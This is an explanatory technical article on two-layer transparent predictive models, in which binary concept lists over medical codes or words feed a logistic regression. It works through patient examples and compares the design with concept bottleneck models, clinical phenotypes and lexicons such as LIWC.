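# Transparent two-layer models: named concepts built from raw features, with a weighted sum on top

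## What a two-layer transparent model is

A two-layer transparent model is a predictive model that works in two steps, both simple enough for a person to follow by hand. Its *concept layer* turns many *raw features* (single measured inputs, such as how often a diagnosis code occurs in a patient's record) into a few *concepts*, named properties such as "anxiety". Its *prediction layer* gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of the concepts that apply. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) give the fullest description of the design in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*. They intended it for medical records and also tried it on restaurant reviews.

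A hospital record is a long list of very specific codes. The medical dataset that Lage and Doshi-Velez used covers 9,802 patients with depression from a Boston-area hospital, and describes each patient with 989 numbers that count how often each diagnosis, prescription or procedure appears. Clinicians reason with broader concepts. A clinician who sees a code for generalized anxiety and a prescription for lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, thinks "this patient has anxiety".

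Even a weighted sum, the usual example of a readable model, is hard to read when it is built directly on 989 raw features. Nobody can hold 989 weights in mind, and single weights can mislead. When two codes are near-synonyms and tend to occur together, one may get a large weight and the other almost none. The sign of a weight can also depend on what else is in the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also contains markers of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

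### The form and its three constraints

In symbols, the model is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the patient's list of raw counts, g is the concept layer, f is the prediction layer and ŷ is the prediction. The concept layer returns a list c of zeros and ones, one entry per concept, and f takes only c as its input. A code that belongs to no concept therefore cannot affect the prediction, however informative it might be.

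Lage and Doshi-Velez treat the choice of f and g as an optimisation problem. The aim is to make f(g(x)) agree with the true outcomes as often as possible, subject to these constraints:

- f is interpretable
- g is interpretable
- g is intuitive

Two-layer transparent models are interpretable because the form of each layer is fixed in advance. The prediction layer is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The concept layer is a set of lists showing which codes count towards which concept, stored as a matrix A of zeros and ones.

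A concept is intuitive if it matches what the user already understands by its name. A list of features can be readable without meeting this requirement. For example, the list for "anxiety" might contain the code "other insomnia". Users can see the code, and it might improve the predictions, but a psychiatrist would object that insomnia is not anxiety, and the weight on "anxiety" would no longer mean what it appears to mean.

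Lage and Doshi-Velez ask the user whether a concept is intuitive, because the answer depends on how that user understands the field and the data cannot settle it. Under their working test, g is intuitive when the user accepts every *association* in it. An association is the statement that one raw feature is evidence for one concept. This test is somewhat weaker than the ordinary meaning of "intuitive" because it checks only the features listed under a concept, not those missing from the list. Lage and Doshi-Velez also allow that a user might accept an association that makes the concept a worse match for the user's own idea of it.

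If the constraints hold, a user who has checked the lists once can interpret the whole model by looking at f alone, which means reading a few weights instead of 989.

### What "transparent" means

Lipton's essay separates several meanings of "interpretable", a word researchers were applying to all sorts of models without saying what they meant. The strictest is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lage and Doshi-Velez adopt this sense of "transparent". *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton also considers whether the learning algorithm is transparent, for instance whether training provably reaches a unique solution, but that concerns how a model is trained, not how it computes.

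Lipton concedes that what counts as reasonable time is a matter of judgement. No family of models is transparent by nature, because a weighted sum over very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

An easy way to shorten a long weighted sum is to combine the raw features into a few well-designed ones first. But Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as neural networks, and that they lose decomposability as a result, because the engineered inputs no longer mean anything to a reader. A concept layer is also a form of feature engineering. It avoids this problem only if people can see how each concept is built, so g has to be transparent as well as f.

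Readability also depends on the reader. A list such as "lorazepam, alprazolam" is clear to a psychiatrist, but a patient may have to look up both words. For this reason, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a review of roughly 400 publications, includes the audience in its definition of explainability.

### The case against explaining afterwards

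The usual alternative is to make the predictive model as complicated as accuracy requires, then fit a simpler model that imitates it to explain its predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine or criminal justice. If the simpler model always matched the original, it could replace it. So if the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't be sure which cases those are.

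Agreement between an imitation and the original model would not be enough, because the two can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation can use race even if the original does not. An imitation also adds a second model to debug when something goes wrong.

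Rudin calls the idea of a general trade-off between transparency and accuracy a myth. For structured data with naturally meaningful features, simple classifiers often do about as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then repairing the data improved performance significantly.

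Hospital codes are structured, but they have trouble meeting the condition about meaningful features because there are too many of them and each is too narrow. Lage and Doshi-Velez observe that earlier transparent models were built on the assumption that the raw features meant something to the reader. Their concept layer is meant to supply the missing meaning, but in both of their tests, every concept-based method predicted less well than a neural network or a random forest working on the raw features. Lipton cautions that winning doctors' trust with transparent models in the short term might conflict with improving health care in the long term. Rudin's point about imitations holds however large the loss in accuracy is, but it doesn't settle how much loss a hospital should accept.

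### When the concept layer is a neural network

Most researchers know the form f(g(x)) from a related design, the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts first and then bases its final prediction on those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested the design on two tasks. One model graded the severity of osteoarthritis in knee x-rays through ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other worked with photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. In both models, g is a large neural network that computes the concepts from pixels, and nobody can follow its computation by hand. The function f is a weighted sum in the bird model but a small three-layer network in the knee model, so neither half of the knee model is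 transparent, although its concepts have names.

Such models have two accuracies. *Task accuracy* is how often the final prediction is right, and *concept accuracy* is how often the concept values match a reference, here the labels that came with the images. Koh and colleagues' models did well on both. On the knee images, their best models had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.44 for an ordinary network without concepts. On the bird photographs, the best version named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network, and got about 3% of the individual concept values wrong. Adding the concepts afterwards worked less well. When Koh and colleagues tried to predict the same bird concepts from the ordinary network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, about 9% of the values were wrong.

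Named concepts also make *intervention* possible. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that concept's value by hand and see the new prediction. In a simulation that replaced predicted concept values with the true ones, correcting just two concepts cut the error on the knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network in f with a weighted sum, accuracy before any correction stayed much the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

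The weakness of an opaque concept layer is that an intervention can correct a concept's value without showing what produced it. Any interpretation of f assumes that the concepts are named accurately. Suppose the value called "bone spur" responds to a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images. Then the statement "bone spurs raised the predicted grade" is false, however readable f is, and so is every other statement about that concept's weight. Lage and Doshi-Velez require a readable g mainly for this reason. Without it, the accidental correlations that interpretability is supposed to expose can enter through the concepts and distort the interpretation of the entire model.

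High concept accuracy does not rule the problem out. Koh and colleagues note that a model that relies on the accidental pattern will still score well if the images used for checking share that pattern. They also created such a pattern by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenery. Each species had one type of scenery during training, and the scenery was shuffled for the test. The bottleneck models did better than the ordinary network, with about 48% of species wrong against 63%, because each concept occurs in several species and so against several backgrounds. But they got about 7% of the concept values wrong, roughly twice the figure for the normal photographs. Pasted images may simply be harder, though the rise suggests that the detectors for wing colour and other concepts had partly learned the scenery.

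In a transparent concept layer, a mistake of this kind appears as an entry in a concept's list of raw features, so a user who finds "other insomnia" under "anxiety" can delete it. A concept's value can still carry information beyond what its name states, which researchers call *leakage*, and the lists need raw features that have names, which pixels lack. Lists are also useful for medical records because they don't require concept labels. Koh and colleagues' method needs those labels for its training cases, and working through a patient's chart to decide whether the patient had a condition takes far longer than looking at a bird's wing.

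### Ancestry

Koh and colleagues present their model as the revival of an old idea. Two groups had already put named attributes between an image and the answer in 2009. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, decided whether two photographs show the same person by comparing scores on 65 traits, such as "eyeglasses" and "rosy cheeks". However, the trait detectors and the final comparison were all support vector machines of a kind that nobody can work through by hand. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used descriptions based on 85 attributes to recognise animals that were not in the training pictures. The link between attributes and animals was a table for 50 animals, which a person could read. The dataset's home page at the Austrian research institute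 ISTA, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), traces the table to a 1991 cognitive science paper. Neural networks that went straight from pixels to the answer soon became more accurate than these systems.

The transparent version owes more to work on text and on medical records. Topic models sort the words in a large collection of text into groups that tend to occur together, and Hu, Boyd-Graber and colleagues let users correct these groups in *Interactive Topic Modeling* (2014). In a 700-topic model at the US National Institutes of Health, one topic had mixed up the urinary and nervous systems. An instruction to keep "bladder" apart from "spinal cord" removed most of the urinary terms. The data can override such instructions, whereas in Lage and Doshi-Velez's method a code that the user rejects stays off the list. The lists come from medicine, where researchers who work with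 health records commonly define a condition by hand and count a patient as having it once the number of relevant codes reaches a threshold. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite work on bipolar disorder, among other examples. They simplified this practice for their concept layer, reasoning that clinicians can read such definitions because they already use them. Comorbidity indices, which score a patient's other illnesses, put a weighted sum on top of similar lists.

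### The wider family in 2026

Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, survey more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, two of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. They count Lage and Doshi-Velez among the works that started this research, but most later work followed Koh and colleagues. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images. The weighted sum is by far the most popular prediction layer, and the concept layer is typically a deep network. Knab and colleagues call this arrangement "selective interpretability", meaning that a person can follow the reasoning from the concepts onward but not how the concepts are detected. They defend it as practical because full interpretability is often unattainable for inputs as complex as images.

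Researchers have given little attention to tables of named features, where a transparent concept layer is feasible. Seven of the works that Knab and colleagues catalogue use such tables, and only two of those use no other kind of data. Knab and colleagues list Lage and Doshi-Velez's concept layer under multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, although it is a table of zeros and ones. Few studies across the family involve real users, and Lage and Doshi-Velez also relied on simulated answers for their experiments.

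## How a table of associations turns raw features into concepts

The concept lists form a table, the matrix A, with one row for each of the D raw features and one column for each of the C concepts. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if feature i is on the list for concept j, and 0 otherwise. To find the value of concept j for a patient, multiply each of the patient's counts by the entry in column j and add up the results. The concept is present if the total is at least 1:

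c_j = 1 if A_1j·x_1 + A_2j·x_2 + … + A_Dj·x_D ≥ 1, and c_j = 0 otherwise

For their psychiatric dataset, Lage and Doshi-Velez wrote reference lists for four concepts: anxiety, addiction, female gender, and hospital or emergency care. With 989 features, the full table has 3,956 cells, but only a little over 110 of them contain a 1, so people can read it as four lists. The anxiety list contains five diagnosis codes and six drugs.

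### A worked patient

In a small example, the table has six features and three concepts. The patient has one code for generalised anxiety, three lorazepam prescriptions, two codes for other insomnia and one emergency visit, with no code for alcohol abuse or nicotine.

| Raw feature | Patient's count | Anxiety | Addiction | Hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
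| Lorazepam | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other insomnia | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency visit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nicotine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are 1 + 3 = 4 for anxiety, 0 for addiction and 1 for hospital care, so the concept values are (1, 0, 1). The insomnia row contains only zeros, so the two insomnia codes have no effect on the prediction.

Suppose someone adds insomnia to the anxiety list. This patient's total rises from 4 to 6, but the concept was already on, so the result is still (1, 0, 1). The new entry changes the result only for patients who have an insomnia code and nothing else on the list. For example, a patient with one insomnia code and no other codes moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), and the model now counts that patient as having anxiety. To see the effect of the new entry, a reviewer needs to test the list on patients like this one, because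 the results for patients with obvious anxiety will not change.

### Why the rule is a logical OR

Counts are whole numbers and never negative, and the table entries are 0 or 1. Each product in the sum is therefore either 0 or at least 1, and the total reaches 1 exactly when the patient has at least one of the listed features. In the small table, "anxiety" means

generalised anxiety OR lorazepam

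A reader can go down the list and stop at the first match without doing any arithmetic, so three lorazepam prescriptions count the same as one.

This reading holds only if the raw features are counts. If age were on a list, the concept would be on for everybody aged one or over. Percentages could leave the concept off even when a listed word is present, because a word that makes up 2% of a text adds only 0.02 to the total. Lage and Doshi-Velez removed age and dates from their data, though they say that a real clinical application would include them. Such features would first need a cut-off, such as "over 65", to turn them into a yes or a no.

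### What the OR rules out

Changing an entry from 0 to 1 adds that feature's count to the total, which can never lower the total. So a new entry can switch a concept on for some patients but can't switch it off for anyone. The only way to narrow a concept is to delete entries.

In *Computable phenotypes to identify respiratory viral infections in the All of Us*, Waxse, Bustos Carrillo and colleagues (2025) compared definitions based on medical codes with laboratory results from a large American research programme. For influenza, the rule "at least one influenza code" found 1,315 of 1,968 confirmed episodes and wrongly flagged 572 others. When they added antiviral prescriptions to the list, the rule flagged 181 more true episodes and 206 more false ones. This raised sensitivity, the share of true cases found, from 66.8% to 76.0%, but lowered positive predictive value, the share of flagged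 cases that are true, from 69.7% to 65.8%.

A long list of words can also switch a concept on for nearly every example. In their restaurant data, Lage and Doshi-Velez kept only words that occur in the reviews of 10% to 25% of restaurants. Their list for "mention of service" has 23 different words, including "waiter" and "refill". If each word occurred for only 10% of restaurants, independently of the others, about 91% of restaurants (1 − 0.9²³) would have at least one of them. Real words tend to occur together, so the true share is probably lower. Still, a concept that is on for nearly every restaurant does little to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

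An OR cannot express "unless" or "together with". Lorazepam counts as anxiety even when a doctor prescribed it for seizures, and "creamy" counts as positive food texture even in "not creamy enough". The restaurant model pools all the reviews of a restaurant, so one such phrase is enough to set the concept to 1. An OR also ignores degree, so one old code for panic disorder and two years of weekly treatment both give a 1.

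The yes-or-no values also limit how many different predictions the model can make. The prediction layer's only input is the concept values, so a model with C concepts can make at most 2^C different predictions, which is 8 for three concepts and 16 for four. With four concepts, the 9,802 psychiatric patients fall into at most 16 groups, averaging more than 600 patients each, and everyone in a group gets the same predicted probability.

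That puts a ceiling on task accuracy, whatever the prediction layer. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best it can do is choose the more common outcome in each group:

highest possible accuracy = sum over groups of (share of all patients in the group × share of the group with its more common outcome)

If the more common outcome in each group accounts for 60% of its patients, no prediction layer can be right for more than 60% of those patients. Because the model makes only one prediction per group, a reader can write out everything a four-concept model will ever predict in 16 lines. Each extra concept doubles the number of lines.

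### Richer definitions that people can still read

The smallest extension is to bring back the count threshold from clinical case definitions, so that a concept needs two or more codes instead of one. Thresholds are usually used because a single code can be weak evidence. Abend, He and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States*, point out that American billing requires a provisional diagnosis to justify a test, so a patient can receive the code for a disease that the test then rules out. They counted only patients with two codes at least 30 days apart. Accepting a single code would have raised the case counts for six diseases by 31% to 53%. Applying their rule requires dates as well as totals, because two codes from the same afternoon give the same count as two from different years.

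For influenza, the threshold costs much more than it gains, as Waxse and colleagues' figures show:

| Influenza codes required | True cases found | Flagged cases that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 66.8% | 69.7% |
| 2 or more | 35.1% | 78.1% |
| 3 or more | 18.3% | 84.1% |

Of the influenza definitions tested, the broadest, which required only a single code or an antiviral prescription, had the highest overall correlation with the laboratory results (0.69, against 0.38 for three codes). Influenza likely differs from autoimmune disease here because it is short and may leave only one code, while a chronic illness keeps producing them. If so, each concept needs its own threshold, and the user has one more number to judge per concept. The number of codes also partly reflects severity. Waxse and colleagues found that hospital admission became more common as the number of codes rose, so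 a high threshold can shift the concept from having influenza towards being hospitalized with it.

Requiring two different kinds of evidence can work better than requiring more of the same kind. Requiring both an influenza code and an antiviral prescription was right 87.1% of the time, more often than requiring three influenza codes. The plain table cannot represent this kind of AND rule.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that concepts in tables should be ANDs of value ranges. For example, they define financial instability as an income between $15,000 and $25,000 and a debt above $5,000. They object to definitions that list features without giving the values that count. This objection matters less for diagnosis codes, where presence is most of the information, but it is decisive for income, because listing income as a feature doesn't show whether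 a high or low income counts. With ranges, every concept has cut-offs to check. The paper is a position paper with no new method or experiment, and it reports finding very few existing models that learn concepts for tabular data.

Checklists combine cut-offs and counting. A checklist gives a positive prediction when at least T of its M yes-or-no items apply (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024, *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming*). Earlier checklist methods for tabular data also used a matrix of zeros and ones, but each item selected exactly one feature, with a cut-off if that feature was a measurement. Makhija and colleagues extend the items to clinical text and add the missing negation, describing each concept by the presence of some words and the absence of others. But in the text model a neural network computes the items, and the words come from a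 frequency analysis of its output. The words describe the network's behaviour without defining it, so Rudin's objection to explaining a model afterwards applies to them.

A sparse weighted list is a short list of features, each with its own weight, and the concept is present when the weighted sum passes a cut-off. A diagnosis can then count for more than a drug with several uses, and a feature with a negative weight counts against the concept, which works as a limited "unless". Methods such as RiskSLIM and FasterRisk restrict the weights of clinical scores to small whole numbers, which makes the sum easier to do by hand. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) warns, however, that whole-number weights alone do not make a score fit for use.

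The main drawback of defining a concept with a weighted sum is that the reader can no longer judge entries one at a time. In an OR, a reader can decide whether "lorazepam" is reasonable evidence of anxiety without looking at the other entries, but in a weighted sum its effect depends on the other weights and the cut-off. Fitting the weights to data can also bring in odd features. Lage and Doshi-Velez trained sparse weighted definitions from labelled restaurants for comparison, and the five features with the largest weights for positive ambiance were "cozy", "comfortable", "garbage", "receipt" and "macdonalds". Some of this comes from learning with few labels rather than from using weights. Abend and colleagues describe a weighted formula for rheumatoid arthritis, developed at Harvard Medical School, with an area under the curve of 0.95, which means it ranks a patient with the disease above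 one without it about 95% of the time.

Weighted sums make more sense when the raw features are a few measurements. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) computed each concept with a logistic regression on five vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. They constructed five reference concepts, each meaning that one vital sign had passed a clinically worrying threshold. Without concept labels, their method recovered all of them except the one for blood pressure. Five weights per concept are easy to read, and the sum takes into account how high or low each measurement is. However, a weighted sum can only rise or only fall as heart rate increases, so a single concept of this kind cannot mean "too slow or too fast".

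Measurements over time must also be summarised. The method in *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021) reduces each series to readable quantities, such as the share of time above a threshold, and learns from the data how long a period to summarise. The reader then has to check the period as well as the threshold.

Topic models start from the data and need less input from the user. A topic assigns a probability to every feature. An *anchor* is a feature that the user ties to one topic to fix that topic's meaning. In *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016), a doctor looking for diabetes in clinical notes can start with "diabetes" or "insulin", and the method finds related terms. *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015) used anchors that a physician chose for 23 conditions seen in an emergency department.

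However, a topic also collects whatever tends to occur alongside its anchors. After training, a member of the research team for *Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability* named one topic "primary care with some psychiatry". Its most probable codes are three lengths of office visit, followed by two blood tests. The name is a fair summary, but none of these codes by itself indicates psychiatry. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's comparison, the topic anchored on food texture had "vegas" among its top five words.

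Topics and weighted classifiers can also pass on probabilities instead of zeros and ones, so the 2^C limit no longer applies. Lage and Doshi-Velez allow both rival methods this advantage and note that it makes them slightly harder to interpret.

A "noisy-or" is a probabilistic version of the OR that allows for unreliable codes. *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models* (2016) uses it to model how conditions produce observations. Each condition that is present has some chance of producing a given code, and any one of them is enough. An anchor code raises the probability of its condition without proving it. This is closer to how records are created than a rule that treats one code as proof of a condition, but inferring the probable conditions from a patient's codes generally takes too much calculation to do by hand.

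### The same idea for text

Psychologists have long used such tables for words. The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorts the words of a text into psychological categories. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* describes an editor laid out as an association table, with words as rows, categories as columns and an X in each cell where a word belongs to a category. A word can belong to any number of categories. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program comes with more than 100 built-in dictionaries, and the one for "affiliation" has over 350 entries, including "community" and "together". The NRC lexicon, another published table, links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions and two sentiments. *FACET* (2026), a study that estimates personality from people's life stories, uses both LIWC and the NRC lexicon.

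LIWC reports the percentage of words in a text that match each category, whereas an OR records only whether any word matches. A percentage alone doesn't show which words produced it, and according to LIWC's guide, a few very common words often account for most of a category's score. The program therefore also gives figures for single words.

Explicit Semantic Analysis, which Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Shaul Markovitch introduced in 2007, applies the idea on a much larger scale. Every Wikipedia article is a concept named by its title, and each word has a weight for each article. The weight is high when the word is frequent in that article and rare elsewhere. A text's score for an article is the sum of its words' weights for that article. The concepts have clear names and nobody has to write their word lists, but there are hundreds of thousands of concepts, too many for people to check them all.

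A category with a clear name is not necessarily a useful predictor. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) added LIWC categories to neural representations of speech and text in five English and Chinese datasets on depression. As one control, they replaced participants' LIWC scores with those of other people. After correction for multiple tests, none of their planned comparisons showed a reliable benefit from the genuine scores. The largest dataset had only 275 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence about how well LIWC categories predict on their own, because the neural representations may already have contained the same information.

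### Where the table breaks

A 0 means that the record contains none of the listed features, but the patient may still have the condition. Waxse and colleagues found that codes identified only 9.2% of laboratory-confirmed episodes of rhinovirus, the common cold virus. The psychiatric records that Lage and Doshi-Velez used cover the two years before a patient's first antidepressant and leave out codes that fewer than 1% of patients have. A patient treated for addiction five years earlier therefore gets a 0 for addiction unless there is some sign of it in the later record.

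Codes can also be wrong. Abend and colleagues note that type 2 diabetes is often coded as type 1. Grouping codes into broad concepts removes some of these errors, because confusing two codes doesn't matter if both are on the same list. *Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register* reports that a diagnosis of inflammatory bowel disease was correct 93% of the time, while the more specific diagnosis of Crohn's disease was correct 72% of the time. The figures were 96% for dementia of any kind and 64% for Alzheimer's. Users who want broad groups can start from a published table of "phecodes", which sorts diagnosis codes into as many as 1,817 conditions. *A Doubly Robust Framework for Addressing Outcome-Dependent Selection Bias* (2024) builds its definition of cancer from about 100 of them.

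The meaning of a code can change while the list stays the same. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, use of the code for ordinary human coronaviruses rose sharply without a matching rise in positive tests for those viruses. Waxse and colleagues had to discard entries of that code from February 2020 onwards. A user who approved the list in 2019 would have found it just as reasonable a year later.

Words can have several meanings. Lage and Doshi-Velez's list for positive ambiance includes "comfort", which in a restaurant review may well be part of "comfort food". The same problem occurs in medical vocabulary. Their list for female gender contains the diagnosis code 721.0, which stands for cervical spondylosis, a wearing of the joints in the neck. "Cervical" here refers to the neck, not the cervix, so the entry looks like a mistake. A clinician could spot it quickly if the code appeared with its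 full name, but it is easy to miss as a bare number. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant note that matching words to categories automatically gives the same answer every time, but that this does not make the answer valid in context.

Some entries are only indirect evidence of a concept. The addiction list includes procedure codes for drug and alcohol tests, which record that someone ordered a test, whatever its result. The concept "female" consists entirely of indirect evidence, because Lage and Doshi-Velez removed the recorded gender to see whether a concept could be built without it. Its roughly 70 entries include pregnancy tests, cervical smears and mammograms. A woman who had no such care in the two-year window gets a 0, so the concept is closer to "recently received care that mostly women receive".

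Specialist knowledge helps in choosing entries, perhaps especially in psychiatry. *Clinical Research Informatics*, a review of work from 2023, describes a study in which code-based definitions written by people without clinical training did worse in mental health than in infectious disease. But an expert who approves every entry has checked only the list, and the records may still be wrong. Checking the records requires chart review, in which a clinician reads complete patient files, including the free-text notes, and compares them with the concept values. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* describes a bipolar disorder study in which researchers reviewed about 200 of some 50,000 patients this way.

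## How the weighted sum turns concepts into a prediction

The prediction layer takes the concept values and returns a probability. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's psychiatric task, this is the probability that a patient will receive an atypical antipsychotic, such as quetiapine, within a year of a first antidepressant prescription. Logistic regression uses the weighted sum to predict the *log-odds* of the outcome, because the sum can be −3 or 12, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

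The odds of an outcome are its probability p divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3, and a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for an even chance, positive for anything likelier and negative for anything less likely. Since they have no upper or lower limit, a weighted sum can match them:

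ln(p / (1 − p)) = W·c + b = w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_C·c_C + b

W holds one weight per concept. The bias, b, is the score of a patient with none of the concepts. The sigmoid function turns a score back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights and bias that make the outcomes in the training records most probable.

### The patient's prediction

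The patient in the worked example had the concept values (1, 0, 1), meaning anxiety and hospital care but no addiction. Take some invented weights: 0.6 for anxiety, 0.4 for addiction and 0.9 for hospital care, with a bias of −0.7. Then

score = 0.6·1 + 0.4·0 + 0.9·1 − 0.7 = 0.8

and the sigmoid gives a probability of about 0.69.

The same calculation works with odds. Adding 0.9 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.46, which is the *odds ratio* for hospital care. The odds ratio for anxiety is e^0.6, or about 1.82. A patient with none of the concepts has odds of e^−0.7, or about 0.50. Multiplying by 1.82 and 2.46 gives odds of about 2.2, which is again a probability of 0.69.

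The terms of the sum also explain the score exactly. Anxiety added 0.6, hospital care added 0.9, addiction added nothing, and the starting point was −0.7. No second model is needed to approximate the first, so Rudin's objection to explaining a model afterwards does not apply. Anyone can also check a prediction by redoing the sum, which is useful even with published formulas. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, model deaths among simulated heart surgery patients with a score of −1.1 + 0.05 × age, and give a 60-year-old a probability of about 65%. Their formula gives a score of 1.9, which is a probability of about 87%, and rounding in the two coefficients is too small to explain the difference.

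An intervention uses the same arithmetic. If a clinician finds that the emergency visit belongs to another patient and sets hospital care to 0, the score falls to −0.1 and the probability to about 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, the prediction changes from yes to no. The complete model has only eight possible results:

| Anxiety | Addiction | Hospital care | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
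| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

Hospital care always adds 0.9 to the score, but its effect on the probability depends on the score before it is added. It raises this patient's probability from 0.48 to 0.69, but would raise the probability of a patient who already had a score of 3 only from 0.95 to 0.98.

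The probabilities also depend on how common the outcome was in the training data. Lage and Doshi-Velez dropped patients without the outcome until the two classes were equal in size, so a model trained on their data overstates the risk for ordinary patients. If the dropped patients were chosen at random, only the bias needs correcting. If the true rate were 10%, for example, the bias would have to fall by ln 9, about 2.2, which would lower this patient's probability from 0.69 to 0.20.

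### Tracing one raw feature through both layers

A raw feature affects the prediction only if it switches on a concept that no other listed feature already has. This patient has three lorazepam prescriptions and one code for generalised anxiety. Removing the prescriptions leaves the anxiety total at 1, so the concept stays on and the score stays at 0.8. Removing only the anxiety code also leaves the score unchanged. Removing both switches the concept off and lowers the score to 0.2. The single emergency visit is the only evidence of hospital care, so removing it lowers the score by the full 0.9.

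In general, removing feature i lowers the score by

sum over concepts j of A_ij · w_j · (1 if no other feature on list j is present, otherwise 0)

So lorazepam has no fixed weight. It adds 0.6 to the sum for a patient with no other sign of anxiety, but adds nothing for this patient. A reviewer who tests one code at a time could wrongly conclude that neither anxiety code matters here. A code can also be on two lists, and may then switch on both concepts. These effects come from the threshold in the concept layer. Without it, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum over raw features.

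### The limits of reading a weight

The weight for hospital care compares patients who have the concept with patients who lack it but have the same values for anxiety and addiction. The weight could change if the model included other concepts. In Sidebotham and Jones's simulated data, chronic kidney disease is more common among older patients. Taken alone, it has an odds ratio of 2.03 for death. Once the model includes age, sex and the type of surgery, the ratio drops to 1.42, which halves the weight from 0.71 to 0.35.

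Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, note that adding a variable can change an odds ratio even when that variable does not distort the original comparison. Suppose half of all patients have an addiction, whether or not they have anxiety. Anxiety raises the probability of the outcome from 10% to 50% among patients without addiction, and from 50% to 90% among those with addiction. The odds ratio for anxiety is 9 in each group. If the model leaves addiction out, the probability averages 30% without anxiety and 70% with it, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4. So if a weight shifts when someone adds a concept, that doesn't necessarily mean the old weight was misleading.

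Overlapping concepts cause more trouble. Imagine 1,000 patients and two concepts, anxiety and insomnia. Of these patients, 480 have neither concept, and 25% of them have the outcome. Another 480 have both, and 75% of them have the outcome. Only 20 patients have anxiety alone and 20 have insomnia alone. The table shows the fitted weights for three possible sets of outcomes among those 40 patients:

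| Outcomes among 20 with anxiety only | Outcomes among 20 with insomnia only | Weight for anxiety | Weight for insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| 18 | 2 | 3.30 | −1.10 |

The other 960 patients get the same predictions in every row. The first and last rows differ in the outcomes of just 16 patients in 1,000, yet the weight for insomnia goes from clearly positive to clearly negative. Even in the last row, insomnia would have a weight of about 1.9 if it were the model's only concept. The data determine the combined weight well (2.20 in every row) but barely constrain how it is split, so it's safer to read the two weights together.

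This problem is familiar from research on social position, where several measures overlap. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* warns that if a reader takes each weight as the effect of what is unique to that measure, no weight represents what the measures share. The shared part may be what the researchers wanted to study.

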